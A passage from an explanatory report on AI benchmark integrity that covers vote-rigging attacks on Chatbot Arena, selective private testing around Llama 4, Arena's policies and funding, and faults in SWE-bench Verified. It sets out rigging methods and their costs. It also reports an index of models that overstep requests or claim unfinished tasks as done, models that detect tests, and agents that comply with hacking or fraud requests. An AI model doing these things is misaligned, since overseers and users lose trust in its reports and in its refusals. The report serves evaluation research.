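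AlpacaEval's length correction works in much the same way and has the same weakness. Some long answers are better because they contain more useful information, and a correction based on past votes can't fully separate that benefit from the appeal of length itself. It also covers only the features that somebody thought to measure, so a developer could still gain votes by making a model more flattering, for example.

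### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Testing every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. The recalculation confirms the changes they report, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

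| Source of the results | Deletions that change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (web design), human voters | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, expert raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two decisive Arena votes, models ranked 43rd and 45th beat a leading version of GPT-4. Surprising results like these have the most influence because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95 percent chance of beating a weak opponent, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, which is 19 times as much.

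The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the worst possible deletions. Losing two random votes would almost never matter. The top two models were versions of GPT-4 and were practically tied, so a reader who treated them as equals would not have been misled. MT-bench was much more stable, which the researchers think may be due to its expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, and a wider gap at the top would also make a ranking more stable.

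Arena also publishes ranks that allow for statistical uncertainty, so models with similar scores can share a place. This helps, but the researchers still found cases in which a model no longer held first place alone after they deleted a few votes.

Careless voting also makes the rankings less stable. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

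### Recognising an anonymous model

Two papers in January 2025 examined what a dishonest voter could do. The first was *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by Huang, Nasr and colleagues at Google and several universities (the lead author is a different Huang). The researchers had told Arena about the problem in August 2024, and three members of Arena's team joined the project.

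Anonymity protects the ranking only if voters can't tell which model wrote an answer. Asking a model its name often reveals it, but Arena discards votes from conversations that mention model names. A model's wording can also identify it. The researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained simple programs to recognise a chosen model by the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the programs were right more than 95 percent of the time for most models. A developer could identify its own model even more easily by keeping a record of everything the model wrote.

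An attacker who recognises a model can vote for it whenever it appears. By a rough calculation, if a model has n honest votes and wins about half its contests, m false wins raise its score by about 350 × m/n points. With 20,000 honest votes, 700 false ones would add about 12 points, slightly more than Carbon's lead over Argon in November 2026.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated the number of false votes needed more carefully by adding them to about 1.7 million real votes in an offline copy of the ranking. They assumed the attacker identified the target correctly 95 percent of the time. The table shows what it took to move each model to first place.

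| Model | Starting rank | Honest votes | False votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The paper's headline figure of roughly a thousand votes counts only the votes the attacker casts. The site chooses which models appear, and with 129 available, a given model appears in only about one contest in 65. The attacker therefore has to submit tens of thousands of prompts and skip most contests, which leaves far more activity for the site's operators to detect. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer honest votes. The lowest-ranked model tested could rise four places with 381 false votes.

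### Moving a model without voting on it

The second paper, Min, Pang and colleagues' *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), found that votes in the contests this attacker would skip can help rig the rankings. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can also change a third model's score.

An invented example shows why. Suppose model T has faced only model Y and beaten it 64 percent of the time, while its rival R has faced only model X with the same result. If X and Y are equally good, T and R are tied, each 100 points above its opponent. An attacker now casts false votes in contests between X and Y until Y appears to win 55 percent of them, which puts Y 35 points above X. T is now 35 points above R, although neither took part in a rigged contest, because R's wins came against a model that is now rated lower than the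 one T beat. Real models face many opponents, so each false vote has a much weaker effect, but the attacker can cast useful votes in almost every contest.

In tests with about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues added 20,000 false votes to promote each of several target models. An attacker who voted only when the target appeared raised it by about four places on average, while one who also manipulated contests between other models raised it by about ten. Even when the target never appeared, the second method raised it by at least five places. Adding as many as 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

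Min and colleagues also say that hundreds of false votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. That is plausible where neighbouring models are nearly tied, but their main experiments don't show that a few hundred votes could put a model in first place. The target models started at about 92nd place on average. The first experiments also assumed that the attacker knew every model's identity. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess the identities, and the gains fell to between three and five places.

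The attack also worked on a version of the ranking that corrected for response length. It raised the four models in the realistic test by about four places or more on average, and one small model, Vicuna-7B, by as many as 13.

Both papers show that the weakness exists, but neither shows that anyone has exploited it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. Min and colleagues collected some answers from the real site to check that their program could recognise them, but tested false votes only on a copy of the data.

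### What the defences add to the cost

Arena already had some protection before these studies. It used Cloudflare's service to block bots, limited how often people could vote, and looked for users with suspicious voting patterns. While working with Huang, Nasr and colleagues, it began adding Google's reCAPTCHA, another test for bots, and user logins. The researchers estimated the value of such measures by writing the cost of an attack as

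⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (price of an action) + (cost of recognising the model),

where N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number that one account can perform before the site blocks it, and the brackets mean rounding up. With no defences, the first two terms are close to zero. The researchers put the third at no more than $440, the price of collecting sample answers to 200 prompts from 30 models at about $2.20 a prompt.

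Logins and voting limits raise the first term. If each account could submit 100 prompts, the 45,000 prompts in the Gemini example would require 450 accounts, each with its own email address or phone number. Honest voters already have an email address or phone number, so the extra cost falls mainly on the attacker. But requiring a login may change who takes part, because some people behave differently when they aren't anonymous.

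Rejecting repeated prompts would raise the second term, the researchers reasoned, because an attacker would have to collect new sample answers for every prompt. At $2.20 per prompt, that would bring the cost of the Gemini example to $99,000. This estimate is probably too high, because Min and colleagues trained a single program that identified which of 25 models had written an answer about 79 percent of the time, on prompts it had never seen. An attacker with such a program would not need new samples for each prompt, though the program would become less accurate as new models arrived.

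Detecting suspicious voters has limits too. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared each user's votes with those of ordinary users. This exposed an attacker who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not one who followed the published ranking instead. They then tried publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would also copy its errors. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

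Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote against a model that had more than a 70 percent chance of winning, but their attack still raised the target model six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for unexpected winners, perhaps including the two votes that decided first place in the study by Huang, Shen and colleagues.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues say the defences substantially increase the cost of an attack, but they give no combined figure. They also concede that no defence would stop someone who could afford to hire many real people to vote. Arena promised to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025 so that anyone could reproduce the scores, but the more powerful of Min and colleagues' two methods relies on this kind of data.

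### Bets on the ranking

Betting on Arena's ranking could give someone a reason to spend thousands of dollars manipulating it. In January 2025, when the two papers appeared, Polymarket was already taking bets on which model would lead the ranking at the end of the month (Mousterou, 2025). Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi, another prediction market, offers similar contracts.

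According to DeFi Rate, the two markets have different rules for contracts ending on 31 December 2026. Polymarket users bet on which company will have the top-ranked model at noon Eastern Time, while Kalshi users bet on which model will be ranked first two hours earlier. If Argon overtook Carbon, a Kalshi bet on Carbon could lose while a Polymarket bet on Google would still win. Both markets use the text ranking with style control removed, so long and heavily formatted answers keep their advantage in the ranking that decides the bets.

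Trading on these Polymarket contracts totalled about $202 million between August 2025 and October 2026, and trading on Kalshi about $12 million, based on DeFi Rate's monthly figures. Monthly trading on Polymarket peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. These totals overstate what a manipulator could win, because the same contract counts each time someone trades it and a large purchase pushes up the price. Swapping the ranks of two closely scored models from the same company would probably take fewer votes than changing the leading company, but it would pay out only on Kalshi, where trading in October 2026 was less than $100,000.

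Still, the markets give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to interfere. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* gives the example of a campaign that raises the chance of a result from 20 to 70 percent. For a trader who has bought 50,000 contracts at 20 cents each, the expected payout would rise from $10,000 to $35,000, so the campaign would be worth up to $25,000. The false votes also only need to last until the ranking is checked to settle the market, so the campaign can succeed even if Arena finds and removes them the next day.

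Castle, which sells protection against bots and so benefits from concern about them, describes a case from music. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart, and the prediction market Kalshi paid out on bets that it would reach number one. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. There is no public proof that anyone who held the bets had bought the streams. Castle suggests that prediction markets delay payment while a platform is still checking for fraud.

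No case of vote rigging on Arena has been publicly confirmed. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their paper, Arena said it knew of no attempts, and Castle cited none in an article written after the Spotify case. One forum user claimed to have won thousands of dollars on prediction markets by casting automated votes on Arena, but the claim has not been verified and the post has since been removed. Arena's team replied that it had protections against such votes, but other users noticed that the team didn't say whether it had found and discarded this person's votes.

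The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has rigged the ranking. A clumsy campaign would probably leave traces, such as hundreds of new accounts that all favour one model. A careful attacker would spread the votes over many older accounts and agree with the majority most of the time. The published voting data might not reveal such a campaign, and only Arena has the login and network records that could link the accounts.

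## Private testing on Arena and the Llama 4 dispute, 2025 to 2026

A developer can also climb Arena's ranking when every vote is honest. Arena lets companies test unreleased models on its visitors under code names. If a company tests 20 versions and publishes only the best result, that is selective disclosure, because readers never see the other 19 scores. Few people outside the companies knew how common such testing was until Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025.

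### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched its Llama 4 models with an Arena score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. The score came from a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and users soon noticed that it behaved differently.

Arena responded on 8 April in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) copied to his blog. It released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the answers, and added the public version of Maverick to the site to be scored separately. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its own rules.

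Apart from the word "experimental" in the ranked model's name, readers of the ranking had little reason to think that the downloadable model was a different one. Arena shares some of the blame because it ranked a model that Meta had not released, yet wrote soon afterwards that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

The doubts soon spread beyond Arena. According to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*, many outside testers who ran Llama 4 on other benchmarks got results that didn't match Meta's. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta attributed the gaps to differences between the cloud services that ran the models, as Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* recounts. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the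 team had improved its scores by choosing a different version of the model for each test.

Branford and Kraft treat LeCun's remarks as an admission of manipulation. That seems fair for Arena, which had independently confirmed that the ranked model was not the released one. The case is weaker for the other benchmarks. The quoted remarks don't name them, and LeCun was leaving to found his own company and criticised Meta on several counts in the same interview. Still, he was describing his own employer's conduct, and his account explains the outside testers' results better than differences between cloud services alone.

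Meta gained little from the score. People discovered the substitution within days, partly because anyone could download the public model and compare. Users would have found it harder to catch a company that does not let them download its model. LeCun also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

### An audit by a competitor

Later that month Shivalika Singh and 12 colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this interest and said it had prompted the study. After submitting a model in 2024, they noticed that it appeared in fewer contests than its commercial rivals. In November they asked Arena why, and learned during the discussion that some companies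 were privately testing several versions at once.

Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers had to find them on the site. Between January and March 2025 they collected about 5,800 contests, asking each anonymous model which company had developed it. They attributed a model to a company when its answers consistently named that company. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. They found another 16 Meta versions on Arena's ranking for image understanding, for a total of 43. The start-up Reka had one, and no academic laboratory had any.

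These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker. The three months also came just before Meta's April launch, and other companies may have tested just as heavily before theirs. The researchers never saw the private scores, so they could show only that Meta had the opportunity to choose a version because it scored best, not that it had done so. Arena's statement about the experimental Maverick did establish that Meta had tuned at least one version for voters.

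In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring any provider. It said that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers counted only four private Cohere versions, which they had submitted as experiments for the paper, but Arena's figure included image models and covered a slightly longer period. Cohere clearly had access by 2025, though that doesn't show that a university group would have known to ask for it.

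The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had disclosed the practice. The researchers called it an unstated policy, and Arena pointed to rules on unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply, Arena promised to revise the rules to "explicitly state" that all providers may test several versions. Arena had therefore disclosed private testing without spelling out that providers could run many tests in parallel. Private testing was also common. In a post dated 27 April 2025, Arena counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

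Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought Arena's first answer missed the point. Arena had stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released, but the company could still look at all the scores before choosing which model to release. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of versions its developer had tested and the other versions' scores.

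### The best of 27

How much a company gains from choosing depends on whether its versions really differ. Suppose first that they don't. Each version's score is then its true level plus a random error, because different visitors happened to vote on it. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N versions will on average score

σ × m(N)

points too high, where m(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For 27 versions m is about 2.0. With an error of 5 points, luck alone is therefore worth about 10 points, close to the lead that separated Arena's top two models in November 2026.

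An error of 5 points is realistic for a model with 3,000 votes. The error would be about 6 points against equally strong opponents if nobody voted for a tie, and ties make it smaller. Arena put the benefit at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an error of about 4.9 points, since m(50) is 2.25. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, which gives these approximate gains for versions of identical quality.

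| Versions tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 12,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 13 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 27 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 19 points | 11 points | 6 points |

The researchers' simulation produced much larger gains. Their paper reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from testing ten in another. Those figures can't describe the same simulation, because the first requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. Arena correctly objected that the researchers had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily, so the result couldn't show how large the effect was on the real site.

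The researchers also ran a small test on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. This was correct, since each score had a margin of about 21 points. But the researchers objected that a company can benefit from this noise by publishing the luckier score. Readers who check the intervals can allow for this, but most people who quote a rank probably don't check them.

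Luck doesn't carry over to new voters, so if Arena scored a released model only on votes cast after its release, the 10-point advantage would disappear on average. If Arena added the new votes to the old ones, the advantage would shrink more slowly. After 3,000 lucky votes and 2,000 new ones, 6 of the 10 points would remain, and it would take 27,000 new votes to bring the advantage down to 1 point. Arena is correct that the bias eventually vanishes, but a company gets most of its publicity in the first days after a launch, when few new votes have arrived.

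If the versions do differ, and their true levels have a standard deviation of 12 points, an error of 5 points raises the standard deviation of the observed scores to 13, since 12² + 5² = 13². The best of 27 would then score about 26 points above the average version. About 22 of those points (144/169 of the lead) would reflect a real difference, and the other 4 would be luck that disappears with fresh votes.

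Arena regards this lasting gain as a benefit. It wrote that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument holds only if the goal is to satisfy voters' preferences. A company may have several finished candidates that do well on different tasks, and voters may prefer one because of its warmer tone or longer answers. Meta had customised the experimental Maverick for such preferences. A buyer who wants a model for legal research or programming may not benefit from the extra 22 points, and could get a worse product if the developer rejected a candidate better suited to that work.

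Cohere's other test shows how such a choice might arise. It compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different internal benchmarks. On Arena they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Based on the published margins, the 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it was probably not all due to chance. Arena scores would have given a company a clear way to choose between the two versions when its internal benchmarks were split.

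Private testing distorts the ranking because some developers do much more of it than others. If every company tested the same number of versions, and those versions varied to the same degree, the advantages would largely cancel out, because Arena's formula uses only differences between scores.

### Practice on visitors' questions

Private tests also give companies data, because Arena sends each visitor's prompt to both models, and a company that runs its own model can keep every prompt it receives. Under the policy at the time, developers whose models ran on someone else's computers could request only 20 percent of the data involving their models. In Cohere's experiment, going from one private version to three raised the share of prompts it collected from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

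*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open-source models received another 8.9 percent. Part of the imbalance arose because Arena showed some models more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, while the highest daily figure for a Reka model was 3.3 percent.

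Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of contests, not 8.8 percent. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The researchers' 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models, and their two open categories add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure. Arena didn't deny showing the leading models more often. It said it did so to give visitors a better experience, which is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives the leading companies more material to learn from.

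Such material is useful because visitors often repeat questions that have been asked before. The researchers examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, and found that about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. In January, 7.3 percent of the December prompts appeared again word for word. Arena's changing questions therefore protect it from memorisation less than its designers had hoped, although most prompts were still new.

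To test how much the data could help a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same amount of training, varying only the share of examples that came from Arena. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team had selected from visitors' requests. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

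| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112 percent gain on Arena itself. The researchers had defended their choice by citing a 98.6 percent correlation between model rankings on ArenaHard and on Arena. That correlation comes from models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own data. The null model that topped AlpacaEval with one fixed reply is an extreme example of how such a correlation can fail.

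The experiment is nonetheless good evidence that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts, because a gain of 26 points on 500 questions is far too large to be chance. The improvement may also have been real, since MMLU measures factual knowledge and a model could become much better at answering everyday requests without knowing more facts. The researchers wrote that companies were likely using their Arena data in this way, but had no direct evidence.

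### Retired models and changing questions

Arena regularly stops showing older models. Its published code listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in contests, most of them without announcement. The practice affected 89 percent of fully open-source models, 87.8 percent of open-weight models and 80 percent of proprietary ones. Because these rates are fairly close, the lack of disclosure seems a better ground for complaint than bias against open models.

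Removing models can distort scores because Arena combines votes from different periods, and the questions visitors ask change over time. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80 percent in April 2023 to nearly 50 percent in January 2025, while the Russian share rose from 1 percent to 15.7 percent by December 2024. A model that is strong in Russian but was removed early keeps a score based mostly on English questions. Its old results also affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

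The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. The first 1,000 contests used mostly the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 mostly the second. Removing D halfway through changed the final order of the models. In another simulation, they compared only certain pairs of models, and the ranking was wrong because too few contests linked one group of models to another.

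Both simulations used invented models with convenient strengths and weaknesses. They show that retiring models can put a ranking in the wrong order, but not that this had noticeably happened on Arena, where most models had been compared with many others. Arena did not dispute the number of retired models in its list of factual objections, and it agreed to mark those models clearly.

### Arena's rules a year later

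The researchers made five recommendations, and Arena called some of their suggestions constructive. Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, shows what it had done about the recommendations after a year.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in April 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | Developers see private results and may withdraw an unreleased model | Refused |
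| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several versions, as far as the system's capacity allows | Refused |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both worse and more expensive than others | Refused |
| Show most often the pairs whose results are least certain | Public models usually have equal chances, with extra contests for new and leading ones | Partly adopted |
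| List every retired model | A public list records all models retired from contests | Adopted |

Arena adopted a label instead of publication and limits. In 2025 it had planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The 2026 rule covers every model that collected votes before its release, regardless of how many versions the developer tested. The score stays "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive, but the rule sets no fixed number. Fresh votes correct for a lucky early score, provided that the early votes eventually carry little weight. They don't correct for developers choosing versions that suit the voters, and readers still can't see how many versions a developer tested.

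The rules are stricter for public models. Once Arena starts testing one, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. Developers can avoid this only by testing before release, which gives them another reason to do so. The policy leaves ample room for pre-release testing, since only 20 percent of contests must be between two public models.

Arena also closed the loophole that Meta had used. A developer may now have a score published shortly before a model's general release, but it must publicly announce that the model will be available within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and keep the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version, as would have happened to the experimental Maverick under these rules.

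A written statement is still a promise, but it is better than the verbal one that Epoch AI accepted from OpenAI over FrontierMath, because a company that breaks a written promise can't easily blame a misunderstanding. Anyone can check whether a downloadable model matches the statement, but a company that runs its own model can alter the model without changing its name, and Arena would have to notice a difference in the answers to detect the change.

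Arena responds to complaints about uneven sampling by reweighting the votes, so that a model doesn't gain or lose points merely by appearing more often. Reweighting can correct the scores on average, but a model with few contests still has a less certain score, and its developer collects fewer prompts.

Arena's 2026 policy is less open about data than the 2025 policy it replaced. In 2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public ranking, and said it would give developers samples of up to 20 percent of the votes from a private test. In the 2026 policy, Arena promises to release only "a fraction" of the data. It also says it shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, and it no longer states a limit.

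Willison also discussed the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's proposal to use OpenRouter's rankings as an alternative to Arena. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies' models and ranks the models by usage. Its customers pay for the models they choose and have work to get done, so they have good reason to choose carefully. But price also affects their choices, and Willison pointed out that one very large customer could move the ranking by switching models.

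### A ranking paid for by the companies it ranks

Arena became a company in the same month as the Llama 4 dispute. In May 2025 LMArena announced its first funding from investors and pledged that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". In September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's visitors. The company's value then rose quickly.

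| Date | Investment | Company valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | – |

The January investment followed one of $100 million the previous May, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The October figures and the earlier revenue come from a Chinese report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Annualised revenue is the current rate of income projected over a year. Constantin writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that Arena's income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring. A large customer could therefore cut its spending quickly, which gives it more influence over Arena than a subscriber with a long contract would have.

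*Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, points out that the laboratories competing on Arena's public ranking also pay for private tests. Even the suspicion that money affects the ranking could hurt Arena, because its visitors and customers come for a ranking they can trust. This gives Arena a strong reason to stay honest, but an equally strong reason to play down any bias it finds.

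In Arena's defence, Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* points out that only votes on anonymous answers count and that paid and public tests use the same system. Arena's customers are one another's rivals, so each has reason to expose any favour shown to another. These are good arguments against the idea that Arena sells leaderboard places outright, and nobody has published evidence that a payment changed a model's rank.

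Anonymity protects the ranking from biased voters but not from a biased operator. Arena decides which models to show more often, when to retire a model, how to correct for style and when a score is no longer preliminary. The top two models are 11 points apart, so a small, defensible change to one of these rules could decide first place. Arena publishes its code and logs changes to its method, which makes such a change easier to spot but doesn't show whether it was justified.

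A paying customer can also gain an advantage without favouritism from Arena. It can buy detailed feedback on what Arena's visitors like and use it to build a model they will like more. The ranking would then partly reflect who had bought the feedback, even if every vote was sincere and Arena applied its rules equally.

### From preferences to safety

With its October funding, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which measures whether models behave as users intended. IT之家 reports that the index covers three kinds of misbehaviour: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished tasks that are unfinished. OpenAI had several models near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model can detect that it is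 being tested, and that a neutral third party should check how models behave in real use.

The index draws on sessions in which visitors give a model a longer task, such as fixing a program or researching a question. In one week Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks, and models used at least one tool, such as a web search, in about three quarters of sessions. Real requests should be harder for a model to recognise as a test than a fixed set of questions. But Arena shares these conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models, so a company could train on very similar material.

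On 3 December 2026 Arena published its first safety ranking for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, including attempts at hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy. It gave each request to 15 open-weight models, five times per model, in a sealed environment without internet access. Other models then judged whether the agents had helped.

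On average, the agents complied in about 15 percent of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6 percent, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2 percent. The agents complied at least once in five tries with an average of 28.8 percent of requests. If each run had independently carried a 15 percent chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 56 percent, so the models must have consistently refused some requests and repeatedly complied with others.

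This ranking gives Arena more discretion than its original one, which is based on visitors' votes for the better chatbot answer. Here Arena chose the requests, the environment and the models that judged the results. It also began with open-weight models only, leaving out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Arena called the ranking a preview and said it would test closed models next by the same method. Those results will show whether Arena is willing to publish a poor safety score for a leading laboratory.

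## Coding benchmarks adopted and abandoned, 2024 to 2026

Arena's ranking depends on what visitors like. A computer can check code by running it, so coding tests seemed to offer a more objective comparison. The best known of them took their problems and checks from real software projects. In 2026 OpenAI abandoned two of these tests less than five months apart.

### From a bug report to a test

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023 to test whether language models could repair real software. Each problem began as a bug report or feature request for one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer had resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change that usually came with new tests.

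To turn this into a benchmark problem, the researchers restored the code to its state before the fix. The model receives that code and the text of the issue, and writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests withheld from the model. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed before and after the fix, so they should show whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

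The original developers had written the new tests to check their own fix, so the tests could reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model couldn't read.

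To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, or reported another major fault, OpenAI discarded the problem. This removed 68.3 percent of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for the benchmark.

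GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 16 percent on the original test and 33.2 percent on the new one. The new set contained more easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so faulty problems had probably lowered the original scores. OpenAI released all the developers' ratings and warned that models trained on web text had probably already seen some of the problems.

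### Scores in launch posts and purchasing

AI companies soon advertised their SWE-bench scores. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that the companies "love to list" when they release a model. He welcomed a new run by the benchmark's own team because its scores didn't come from the companies.

Buyers paid attention to benchmark scores too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey showing that 100 chief information officers, the executives who choose technology for large companies, had come to use external benchmark scores routinely when choosing models. The scores may not have decided the choice, but their use gives developers a commercial reason to want higher ones. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a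 team around the model, without knowing that its training data may have included some of the answers.

### The February audit

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether this reflected the models' limits or faults in the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

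The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for features missing from the task description. The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

One narrow test concerned pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's parts. In Python, a programmer can write `a: str = None` to say that `a` should hold text but starts out empty. A user complained that pyreverse ignored the "text" part and asked for the diagram to show `a : String`. A developer could fix this by adding a few lines to existing code, but the original developer wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file begins by importing it. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops with an import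 error before running any of the file's tests, and the grader records a failure. The issue never mentions the name, so a model can pass only if it guesses the name or reproduces it from its training data.

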